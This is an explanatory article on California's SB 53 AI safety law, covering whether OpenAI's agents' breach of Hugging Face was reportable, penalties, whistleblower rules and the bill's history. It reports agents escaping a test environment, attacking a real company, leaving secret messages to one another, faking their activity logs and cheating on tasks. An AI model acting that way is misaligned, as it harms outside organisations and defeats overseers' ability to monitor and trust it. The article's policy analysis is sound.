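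The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks like deception of the developer. But Arnold and Llerena also considered a more innocent reading, in which the agents used every available means to solve the task. An agent that breaks a rule openly hasn't deceived anyone, and when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

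Better evidence came in late August, in a report by METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organizations that OpenAI had allowed to investigate. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Falsifying a log is much closer to the ordinary meaning of deception than escaping is. The statute requires that the agents did this to defeat the company's monitoring, and a lawyer for OpenAI could still question that, since they may have had another reason, such as getting a better score. But this part of the definition now looks easier to satisfy than it did in July.

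**The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it.** SB 53 excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception of the developer. The breach grew out of an evaluation that OpenAI had designed to elicit hacking on a set task in a controlled environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company, and they concluded that the breach arguably meets this requirement. KQED read the exclusion more broadly than its wording allows, writing that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

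Arnold and Llerena thought the requirement that an incident **materially increase catastrophic risk** would be the hardest to satisfy. The breach showed that the models could carry out cyberattacks autonomously, but most improvements in a model's abilities increase the harm it could do, and the legislature can't have meant all of them to count. An intrusion with limited financial damage and no injuries is also far less severe than one that kills more than 50 people.

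A reasonable argument on the other side is that the breach involved a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, which are two of the three routes in the definition of catastrophic risk. The only missing element was the size of the harm, and the deception category does not require that harm to have happened. If agents can do this to an AI company by accident, similar agents could plausibly do far more damage to a hospital network or power company. Whether that is a *material* increase in risk depends on how likely such an attack was before and how likely it looks now, and nobody has a reliable way to measure either.

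It isn't clear whether OpenAI owed California a report. If it did, the report was due by August 5 at the latest, because OpenAI had discovered the breach by July 21. Under New York's law, which was not yet in force, the deadline would have been July 24.

### What Cal OES told the legislature

Two California Assembly committees discussed the breach at a joint hearing on August 10. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, whether the portal had received any reports. Snow replied that the office was sharing information with OpenAI and Anthropic, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" for SB 53 (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, hearing transcript, 2026).

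Snow did not say which part of the definition the breach did not meet. Bauer-Kahan then listed the requirements as she understood them: computing power, money, and either 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. That list overstates the requirements. A developer's revenue doesn't affect its duty to report incidents, a single injury is enough for two of the categories, and the deception category requires no injury. They never discussed the one category that might have applied. OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, declined to give a "categorical legal or policy classification" of the breach until the company had finished its investigation.

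A Cal OES spokesperson later defended the law's narrow scope, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Cal OES's AI portal is indeed the wrong place to report an ordinary crime, such as the theft of a password from an AI company's payroll department. But in the Hugging Face breach, a company's models attacked another business without anyone telling them to. Snow had drawn the same distinction at the hearing, telling legislators that recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta differed from the cyber threats he usually briefed them on because there was no human attacker.

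Anthropic's incidents are even less likely to be reportable than OpenAI's. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its own test logs and found three cases in which its models had got into the systems of real organizations. Its witness, Kyla Guru, said that someone had left the test connected to the internet by mistake, and that the models hadn't broken out of an isolated environment. On that account, the deception category would not apply, because it depends on how a model behaves toward its developer and the models had not deceived Anthropic to get past its controls. The three organizations still had an AI model in their systems without permission, much as Hugging Face did.

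Bauer-Kahan said that SB 53 left "gaping holes" in the information available to the state, and that the companies' voluntary disclosures would probably be more helpful than anything the law required. She was probably right about the Hugging Face breach, since OpenAI had promised to publish a full report on it. But this depends on the company choosing to disclose. In early September, according to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which autonomous agents had hijacked a German website.

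After the hearing, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the breach, and OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Would SB 1047 have covered the breach?

Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, his earlier bill, would have covered the breach because there were multiple ways to trigger it. The bill's definition of an "AI safety incident" mostly supports him. According to Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, this was an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, the bill's term for certain very grave harms, by one of these means:

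- a model autonomously doing something that its user had not requested;
- theft, misuse, unauthorized access, accidental release or escape of a model's weights;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorized use of a model to cause or materially enable a critical harm.

The breach fits the first description well, because OpenAI had asked its agents to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face. The breach probably fits the third too, since the environment meant to contain the agents failed to contain them. Neither description requires an injury or deception, so what the agents were trying to hide would not have mattered.

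OpenAI could still have argued that a contained intrusion with limited damage did not demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, as SB 1047 required for a reportable incident. This requirement resembles the hardest part of SB 53's deception category, although SB 1047 did not require the increase in risk to be material. Wiener is still probably right that OpenAI would have had to report the breach. But a duty to report the breach would not have prevented it, and Wiener's allies base their case for prevention on other parts of SB 1047, such as its audits.

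Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong but did not think the work was finished.

### Showing the risk before reporting it

Arnold and Llerena's main objection goes beyond this breach. To decide whether it must report a deception, a developer has to know what its model was trying to do and whether the event reveals a greater risk of catastrophe. It often can't know either without a long investigation. They compare this to a chicken-and-egg problem: the state wants incident reports so that it can find out about such risks, but the law requires a report only after someone has already found the risk.

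The rule also gives developers a reason not to investigate. Both states' reporting deadlines depend on what the developer has discovered or learned, so a company that thoroughly investigates a strange log entry is more likely to have to report than one that deletes the log. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents, which limits this problem somewhat, but they still decide how thoroughly to investigate.

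Arnold and Llerena would instead require short reports about a wider range of events, including unexpected behavior, advanced abilities in areas such as biology and cyberattacks, and safety or security failures. States could keep the current narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures. Even Singer and colleagues, who regard SB 53 as a critical first step, write in *Trust but Verify* that California will need to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

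A state could widen the reporting trigger without overwhelming Cal OES with trivial reports. It could require a report whenever a model gains unauthorized access to an outside organization's systems, which a developer can usually establish without deciding what the model intended or estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Anthropic's search of 141,000 logs would have produced three reports under such a rule. A duty to report every instance of misbehavior in tests would produce too many reports to be useful, since METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks.

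Snow told the August hearing that Cal OES was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with the legislature on any needed changes. The privacy committee scheduled another hearing for October 27 to review how SB 53 had worked, according to the California Assembly's *Outcomes Review Hearing of SB 53 (Wiener) Statutes of 2025*.

The timing of the Hugging Face case shows how the present rule can fail. OpenAI disclosed the breach on July 21, and any report to California would have been due by August 5. Cal OES said on August 10 that the breach did not meet the threshold. The public did not learn about the faked logs, the best evidence that the breach might have met it, until late August. It learned of them because OpenAI had chosen to let outside investigators in, on the condition that they not assess how well its safeguards had worked.

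## What happens to a developer that breaks the rules?

California's attorney general can sue a large frontier developer that breaks SB 53, and a court can order the developer to pay the state a civil penalty. SB 53 does not provide for prison sentences or let a court or an official take a model off the market. New York will also rely on civil penalties when the RAISE Act takes effect in 2027.

### Who can sue, and for how much

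The California Legislature attached penalties to four kinds of failure:

- failing to publish a required document, or send it to the state, in a form that complies with the law;
- making a false or misleading statement that SB 53 prohibits;
- failing to report a critical safety incident;
- failing to comply with the developer's own frontier AI framework.

In California, a court can order a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. New York's maximum will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, which is lower than in the June 2025 bill. In both states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and only large frontier developers have to pay them.

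Neither law lets members of the public sue over these failures. A business that suffers a cyberattack by a badly contained model would have to sue on other grounds, such as negligence. SB 53 leaves those grounds intact, since its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law".

The maximum penalties are small for companies of this size:

| Annual revenue | $1 million as a share of it | Time to take in $1 million | Time to take in $3 million |
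|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | 17.5 hours | 2.2 days |
| $2 billion | 0.05% | 4.4 hours | 13 hours |
| $10 billion | 0.01% | 53 minutes | 2.6 hours |

Breaking a promise could therefore be profitable. Suppose BigLab, the invented developer with $2 billion in revenue, has promised outside testers two weeks with every finished model, and its next model will bring in $200 million a year. Skipping the tests would let it release two weeks early and earn about $7.7 million in extra revenue. Even if BigLab were certain to get caught, one maximum penalty would take only $1 million of that. An earlier version of SB 53 had a $10 million maximum, but the legislature reduced it, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. A penalty of that size would have wiped out BigLab's gain.

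This calculation assumes that skipping the tests is one violation, but SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations. If BigLab went 100 days without publishing a framework, a court might find one violation or 100, so the maximum penalty could be $1 million or $100 million. The statute requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, which helps the attorney general argue for the higher count, but no court has settled the question.

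A company caught breaking the rules would also have to pay lawyers, hand over internal documents and explain itself to customers. One that sells to banks and hospitals might worry more about the publicity than about the $1 million penalty.

### How a promise becomes enforceable

The last of the four failures is unusual because the developer writes the rule itself. To win, the attorney general would have to show that the developer didn't do something its framework required. The state wouldn't have to prove that anyone was harmed or that the model was dangerous.

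Suppose BigLab promises in its framework that two independent groups will test whether each model can help with biological weapons, but only one group tests the latest model. BigLab has broken the law even if the model turns out to be harmless.

Vaguer wording would have protected BigLab, so companies have a reason to promise little. A company can be penalized for breaking a precise promise such as "We will not release a model until two outside groups have tested it," which is easy to check and easy to break. It would be nearly impossible to break a promise like "We seek outside input where appropriate." Companies also have a reason to be specific, since customers, journalists and legislators can all read the framework, and an obviously empty one may make a company look careless.

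OpenAI is an example of how a company might respond. It has long had a voluntary safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, which sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are. In May 2026 it published the Frontier Governance Framework to address SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI said the older policy includes "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements" and the new one applies the relevant parts of that policy to specific regulatory duties.

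If only the new document counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the company could break a promise that appears only in the old one without violating the duty to comply. That may have been part of the purpose. A more innocent possibility is that OpenAI has duties in two jurisdictions and wanted one document that addressed both. Either way, OpenAI still can't make misleading claims about how it manages catastrophic risk, including claims about the Preparedness Framework.

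### How would the state find out?

Anyone can notice that a company has no framework on its website. But if BigLab secretly skips a promised test or fails to report an incident, the evidence may exist only in internal messages and test logs. SB 53 doesn't provide for routine inspections, so the state would probably learn about such a violation from an employee.

California has two protections for employees who report problems at a developer. Under the state's general whistleblower law, an employer can't retaliate against an employee who reports a violation of the law to the government or to a superior, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the violation occurred. This protection now covers reports of SB 53 violations. SB 53 also protects a smaller group, called *covered employees*, when they report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic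 risk, even if the company hasn't broken any law.

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, finds this definition unclear. It might include only part of the safety team, or it could include everyone who works on information security, because stolen model weights can lead to a critical safety incident.

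Three people at BigLab show how the rules work:

| Person | Protected for reporting that BigLab broke SB 53? | Protected for reporting a catastrophic danger that involves no violation? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer on the safety team | Yes | Yes |
| Accountant | Yes | No |
| Contractor hired to look for dangerous abilities | No | No |

The lack of protection for contractors is probably the most serious gap, because AI companies often hire them for this kind of safety work. LawAI notes that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. Outside evaluation companies aren't protected from retaliation either, so a developer could stop working with one that reported a problem.

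A California Assembly committee analysis of an earlier version of the bill described protections for "employees and contractors of large developers who report risks or noncompliance". The enacted law leaves out contractors and limits reports about lawful but dangerous activity to covered employees. Luskin (2025) criticizes the law's protections in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* but credits it with giving employees a secure channel for their concerns and requiring companies to post notices of their rights.

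The definition of catastrophic risk also limits what covered employees can safely report. If an engineer expects a model to contribute to 40 deaths in one incident, the risk falls below the threshold of more than 50 deaths. She would also have to judge whether the deaths would come from a single incident, and LawAI worries that this uncertainty will discourage people from reporting. New York's act has no whistleblower section, but according to LawAI, the state's existing whistleblower law covers contractors and significant dangers to even one person.

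Under SB 53, a covered employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but journalists are not on the list. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to each person who uses it. Every quarter, the developer must share the reports with its officers and directors, except any officer or director whom a report accuses, who need not receive that report.

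Employees can use the internal channel if they act in good faith, but SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. Someone who reports an honest hunch could use the channel properly and still have no claim under the law if the company identified and fired them.

An employee with a valid claim has a fairly strong position in court. Suppose BigLab fires an engineer three weeks after she tells the attorney general about a skipped test. She has to show that her report, more likely than not, contributed to the firing. BigLab then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can order temporary relief, which stays in force during an appeal, and can make BigLab pay her legal fees.

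California's Labor Commissioner can fine a developer up to $10,000 for retaliation. That is a hundredth of the maximum for SB 53's other violations, so most of the deterrence has to come from employees' lawsuits.

From January 1, 2027, the attorney general must produce an anonymized yearly summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The summary may give the public some idea of how much employees are reporting.

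### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public accusation that a developer had violated SB 53 came from outside the company and relied on published documents. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, says this was the first launch that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI added that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold.

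The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without misalignment safeguards that a High cybersecurity rating required. A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Frontier Governance Framework didn't exist yet, so the Midas Project treated the commitments in the Preparedness Framework as legally binding.

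OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, as Nolan reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (2026). The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but pointed to the model's safety report, where it had explained that the safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods.

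| Reading of the framework | What triggers the misalignment safeguards | Did OpenAI need them for GPT-5.3-Codex? |
|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project's | A High cybersecurity rating | Yes |
| OpenAI's | A High cybersecurity rating together with long-range autonomy | No, if the model lacked that autonomy |

Critics disputed both parts of OpenAI's answer. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the relevant documents were unambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI couldn't be sure the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It had relied on indirect tests and the judgment of its experts, including its internal Safety Advisory Group.

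The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. That seems like good practice, but it is less certain that the law required it. If the explanation in the safety report changed what the framework required, it was arguably a material modification, and OpenAI had 30 days to publish the modified framework with a justification. OpenAI didn't have to publish anything if the explanation only stated what the framework had always meant. A court would have to interpret the ambiguous rule before deciding whether OpenAI had broken it.

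The dispute also shows that making frameworks binding can make caution legally risky. As a precaution, OpenAI rated the model High without definitive evidence that it deserved the rating, and this exposed the company to the allegation. If OpenAI had rated the model lower while it waited for better evidence, the Midas Project would have had a weaker case.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law, including the new AI laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public penalty followed. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, some experts again questioned whether the company had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards, this time for large-scale use by its own staff, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

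### The missing risk tiers

In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times during the year. The new allegations concerned OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company had written specifically to meet its legal duties. In it, OpenAI committed to assess each new model for four kinds of risk and assign each risk a tier from one to three. The four are cyber offense, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

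OpenAI then published no tiers for its preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September, as Forlini found in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026). The company said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It had published evaluations of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project said that policy has no assessment for loss of control.

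This looks like a stronger case than the one in February because it doesn't depend on a disputed reading of one clause. If OpenAI assigned the tiers but didn't publish them, it may have left required results out of its transparency reports, which must summarize the catastrophic risk assessments a company makes under its framework. If it never assigned them, it seems to have departed from its framework.

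OpenAI could argue that its Preparedness evaluations assessed the same risks under another name, at least for cyberattacks and weapons. It could also argue that the tier for harmful manipulation is outside SB 53, since manipulation is not one of the routes to harm in the law's definition of catastrophic risk and the document also addresses European rules. Neither argument explains the missing tier for loss of control.

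The maximum penalty again depends on how violations are counted. For three releases, it would be $3 million if each release is one violation, or $12 million if each of the four missing tiers in each release counts separately. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $12 million in about ten and a half hours.

### California sues OpenAI under older laws

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under laws older and more general than SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office served a subpoena on the company at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

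The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two grounds: the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance, an old legal doctrine about conduct that endangers or interferes with a whole community. Neither the caption nor the complaint's opening paragraphs mention SB 53.

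Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed signs that its agents had already escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. He also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 requires a report on loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, so most or all of those cases may not have been reportable on that ground.

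OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that since the breach, OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, as Johnson reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). Pusateri said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. If Bonta's account is accurate, even an attorney general with a subpoena can struggle to find out what happened at a developer, which makes the limits on whistleblower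 protection more important.

SB 53 could have applied to the breach even if it was not a reportable incident. Cal OES concluded in August only that the breach did not meet the threshold for reporting. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and made misleading assurances about its testing. If those policies were part of its frontier AI framework, or the assurances were about catastrophic risk, that conduct could violate SB 53 even if no one was injured.

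The older laws have advantages for the state, though. SB 53 contains no general duty to test models safely, so Bonta would have had to connect each failure to a specific promise, document or statement. Under the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, he can challenge the testing itself. He can also ask for more than SB 53's capped penalties, and Boone reports that he wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) adds that the state is seeking civil penalties.

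The state could still use SB 53 to support its case by arguing that a violation of SB 53 is an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 expressly leaves other legal remedies intact. But the penalty in SB 53 is a separate remedy in a separate section of the code, and the caption doesn't mention it. As of early December 2026, the attorney general was not publicly known to have sought a penalty under SB 53 itself.

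## How did California move from SB 1047 to disclosure?

Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before California's legislature passed SB 53. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their most powerful models from causing a disaster. SB 53 instead requires the largest developers to publish their safety precautions and follow them. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. After the veto, Newsom commissioned an expert report, and the legislature revised SB 53 several times before passing it.

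### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered companies that spent $10 million modifying a model, according to CalMatters. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis that also summarizes the older bill, describes duties at several stages:

- Before training, a developer had to adopt safety protocols, protect the model from intruders and be able to shut the whole system down.
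- Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep the results and make reasonable efforts to add safeguards.
- Every year, it had to hire an outside auditor to check that it was complying.

The bill also prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The harms it was meant to prevent included mass casualties and property damage above $500 million (Fortune, 2024).

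Even SB 1047 would have let developers release models without state approval. Its Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance, set auditing standards and updated the definition of a covered model, but it would not have reviewed each model before release. Developers would have sent their safety plans to the attorney general, who could have held them liable if their models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). A developer could have released a model as soon as it decided that the model's risk was reasonable.

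Unlike SB 53, SB 1047 would have restricted which models a developer could lawfully release. Suppose BigLab, the invented large developer, finds that its new model can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, and that its safeguards stop only half of attempts. Under SB 1047, releasing that model would probably have been illegal, whatever BigLab had written in its safety plan, and the attorney general could have asked a court to order BigLab to stop. Under SB 53, BigLab can release the model if its own framework allows it and its transparency report summarizes the result.

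SB 1047's penalties were also much larger. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent risk to the public, the developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a repeat offense. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximums would have been $20 million and $60 million. The bill would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to check whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

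The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32–1 in May 2024, and the Assembly passed an amended version by 48–15 in late August.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, exactly a year before he signed SB 53. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, because smaller, specialized models might be equally dangerous or worse.

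He also objected that the bill did not account for how people would use a model, such as whether it would make critical decisions or handle sensitive data. A large model that drafts invitations would have faced the same strict rules as one that helps run a power station. Finally, he wanted any law to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, meaning evidence about how its abilities and risks were developing, and to be able to keep pace with the technology.

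Newsom agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that consequences for bad actors must be enforceable. He didn't single out the audits or the shutdown requirement for criticism, or ask for a law limited to disclosure.

It's a little surprising, then, that he signed SB 53, because two of his objections also apply to it. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and takes no account of how people use a model. Based on his complaint about "stringent standards", my best guess is that he accepted SB 53 because a crude threshold does less damage when the duties are light. If the law wrongly covers a harmless model, its developer has to write documents, but doesn't have to pay for an audit or defend its decision to release.

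Business groups welcomed the veto. Jennifer Barrera, president of the California Chamber of Commerce, called efforts to promote AI safety "critical" but said SB 1047 would have stifled innovation (CalChamber (2024)).

### The California Report on Frontier AI Policy

Newsom then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and UC Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes. They published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and released the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on June 17, according to the Office of the Governor's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025).

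The group called its approach "trust, but verify". Companies would disclose how they manage risk, and others would check. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the report at length, and these passages show how much weight the group put on verification.

The group wanted developers to disclose the risks of their models, their safeguards and how the two relate. It advised companies to share specific vulnerabilities with whoever can fix them before disclosing them publicly. But it wrote that transparency "is not sufficient", because a developer can disclose only what it knows, and developers alone don't fully understand such a new technology.

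It therefore considered third-party assessment "essential". Thousands of outsiders are willing to look for problems, far more than any company employs. They also have more varied backgrounds and, unlike contractors, no commercial ties to the developer. The group drew a comparison with the energy industry, whose internal documents had predicted serious harms years earlier. Independent assessment of that evidence might have let governments act sooner. People who commented on the draft pointed out that AI auditing was an immature field with no agreed standards, and that evaluators struggled to get access to models.

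The group suggested making incident reporting mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. It expected the reports to help governments judge whether further regulation was worth its costs.

Its advice on thresholds was the least convenient for the legislature. The group thought computing power worked best as an easy first filter for finding developers that might deserve a closer look. It cautioned against thresholds based on company size, which could miss a small developer with a powerful model, such as DeepSeek, and catch a huge company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI. Whatever thresholds the state chose, it needed a way to update or replace them.

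Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* acknowledges that the group did not endorse any specific legislation, which let both sides use its report to support their positions. Wiener presented SB 53 as an implementation of the report's recommendations, while trade groups quoted the report to argue that the bill used the wrong thresholds.

### The narrow bill and the July expansion

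Wiener had introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, five months before the final report. In the spring the bill mainly proposed a public computing cluster, CalCompute, and protections for whistleblowers at AI companies. The Senate passed that version 37–0 on May 28, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The unanimous vote is weak evidence of support for the later law, because the bill did not yet require companies to publish anything about safety.

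On July 8, three weeks after the report came out, Senator Scott Wiener added the disclosure duties to SB 53. Large developers would have to publish a safety and security protocol (the forerunner of the frontier AI framework), publish a transparency report with each model, and report critical safety incidents to the attorney general. Wiener said these duties would codify the voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made.

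The timing was also partly due to events in Congress, which had been considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that could have made the effort pointless. The US Senate had just voted 99–1 to remove the ban from a larger bill, and Wiener presented SB 53 as building on that vote.

### The audits that lasted a summer

The Assembly's privacy committee heard the expanded bill on July 16 and passed it 10–0 with amendments Wiener had accepted, most of which made the bill stricter.

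The biggest addition was outside audits. From 2030, a large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needed, and let the auditor send a summary to the attorney general. The committee compared a system without independent checks to letting students grade their own exams. It took the shortage of auditors seriously, but thought a firm deadline more than four years away would give the auditing market time to grow.

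The auditor would have had to answer two questions:

- Had the developer substantially complied with its safety protocol?
- Was any part of the protocol too unclear for the auditor to tell?

The second question could have been very useful, because developers would have had less incentive to make vague promises if an auditor had to list them every year. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned this kind of wording, though the audits would have started too late to catch it.

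The committee also made it a reportable incident when a model first reached one of its developer's own danger thresholds, so the state would have learned about a dangerous ability before anyone misused it. This rule might have required a report on GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution.

Another amendment required developers to disclose whether they could promptly shut down the models they controlled. This was much weaker than SB 1047, which would have required them to have that ability. Under the amendment, a developer could have complied by disclosing that it couldn't shut its models down promptly.

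The committee also added a revenue threshold of $100 million a year. It was responding to the working group's doubts about relying on computing power alone, and it took the figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published nine days earlier. But the working group had also cautioned against this kind of company-size test. The committee justified the threshold as a way to spare smaller start-ups, which is a reasonable aim but doesn't make the law better at finding dangerous models.

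### What changed by September

The legislature amended the bill again on September 2 and September 5. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then held a second hearing, for which it listed thirteen changes, most of them cuts. It explained that the legislature had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

| | July 8 text | After the July 16 hearing | Final text of September 5 |
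|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers above 10^26 operations | The same, if revenue exceeds $100 million | The same, if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Who has lighter duties | Nobody | Nobody | Other developers above 10^26 operations |
| Casualties that make a risk catastrophic | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Outside audits | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |
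| Assessments of internal use | Public | Public | Confidential summaries |
| Who can change which developers are covered | Attorney general, within limits | Attorney general, within limits | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney general | Attorney general | Cal OES |
| Maximum penalty | Left blank | $10,000 to $10 million, depending on intent and danger | $1 million |

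The legislature removed the audits, the duty to report a model that reached a danger threshold, and whistleblower protections for contractors. It also barred cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

The narrower definition of a critical safety incident has probably mattered most so far. The July version required developers to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, loss of control if it damaged property, and a model's deception of its developer even without proof that it had increased catastrophic risk. If the final law had not required that proof, OpenAI would have had much more trouble arguing that the Hugging Face breach was not reportable.

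Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53's deception rule as a world first. Its press release *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from the week after the bill passed, gives the example of a developer that, during routine testing, catches a model lying about how well its safeguards against bioweapons work. The developer would have to report the lie if it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

Not every September change helped the companies. Three of them made the law stricter in some respect:

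- A developer with $80 million in revenue had no duties under the version that came out of the July hearing. Under the final text it must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. (A developer with $300 million in revenue gained, because it moved from the full duties to these lighter ones.)
- The July version required a developer to write, implement and publish its protocol. The final text adds that the developer must "comply with" it, which makes it harder to argue that a broken promise is not a violation.
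- In July, an unknowing mistake that endangered nobody, such as publishing a report late, carried a maximum penalty of $10,000, and a first offender had 30 days to fix it for free. The final maximum is $1 million for any violation, depending on its severity, with no free period.

The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, but the $10 million figure had applied only to a developer that knowingly created a serious danger for at least the second time. A first offense of that kind already carried a maximum of $1 million.

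The move from the attorney general to Cal OES changed which agency would do the everyday work. The state's Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, had expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's final vote, put Cal OES's costs in the low millions of dollars a year. Either way, the state was planning for a small office that would read reports, not one that could test models.

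### The final votes

| Date in 2025 | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 28 | Senate, on the narrow bill | 37–0 |
| July 16 | Assembly privacy committee, adding audits | 10–0 |
| September 11 | Assembly privacy committee, on the final text | 12–1 |
| September 12 | Assembly | 59–7 |
| September 13 | Senate, accepting the Assembly's changes | 29–8 |

The California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) confirms the last of these. Eight senators voted no in September, while none had in May. The bill had become easier for companies to accept since July, but it was still far more demanding than the version the Senate first passed.

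### Who wanted what

The advocacy groups Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53. Labor unions, Common Sense Media and the University of California also supported it. The Secure AI Project and its allies argued that the bill required little beyond what large companies already did voluntarily. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, complained that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops.

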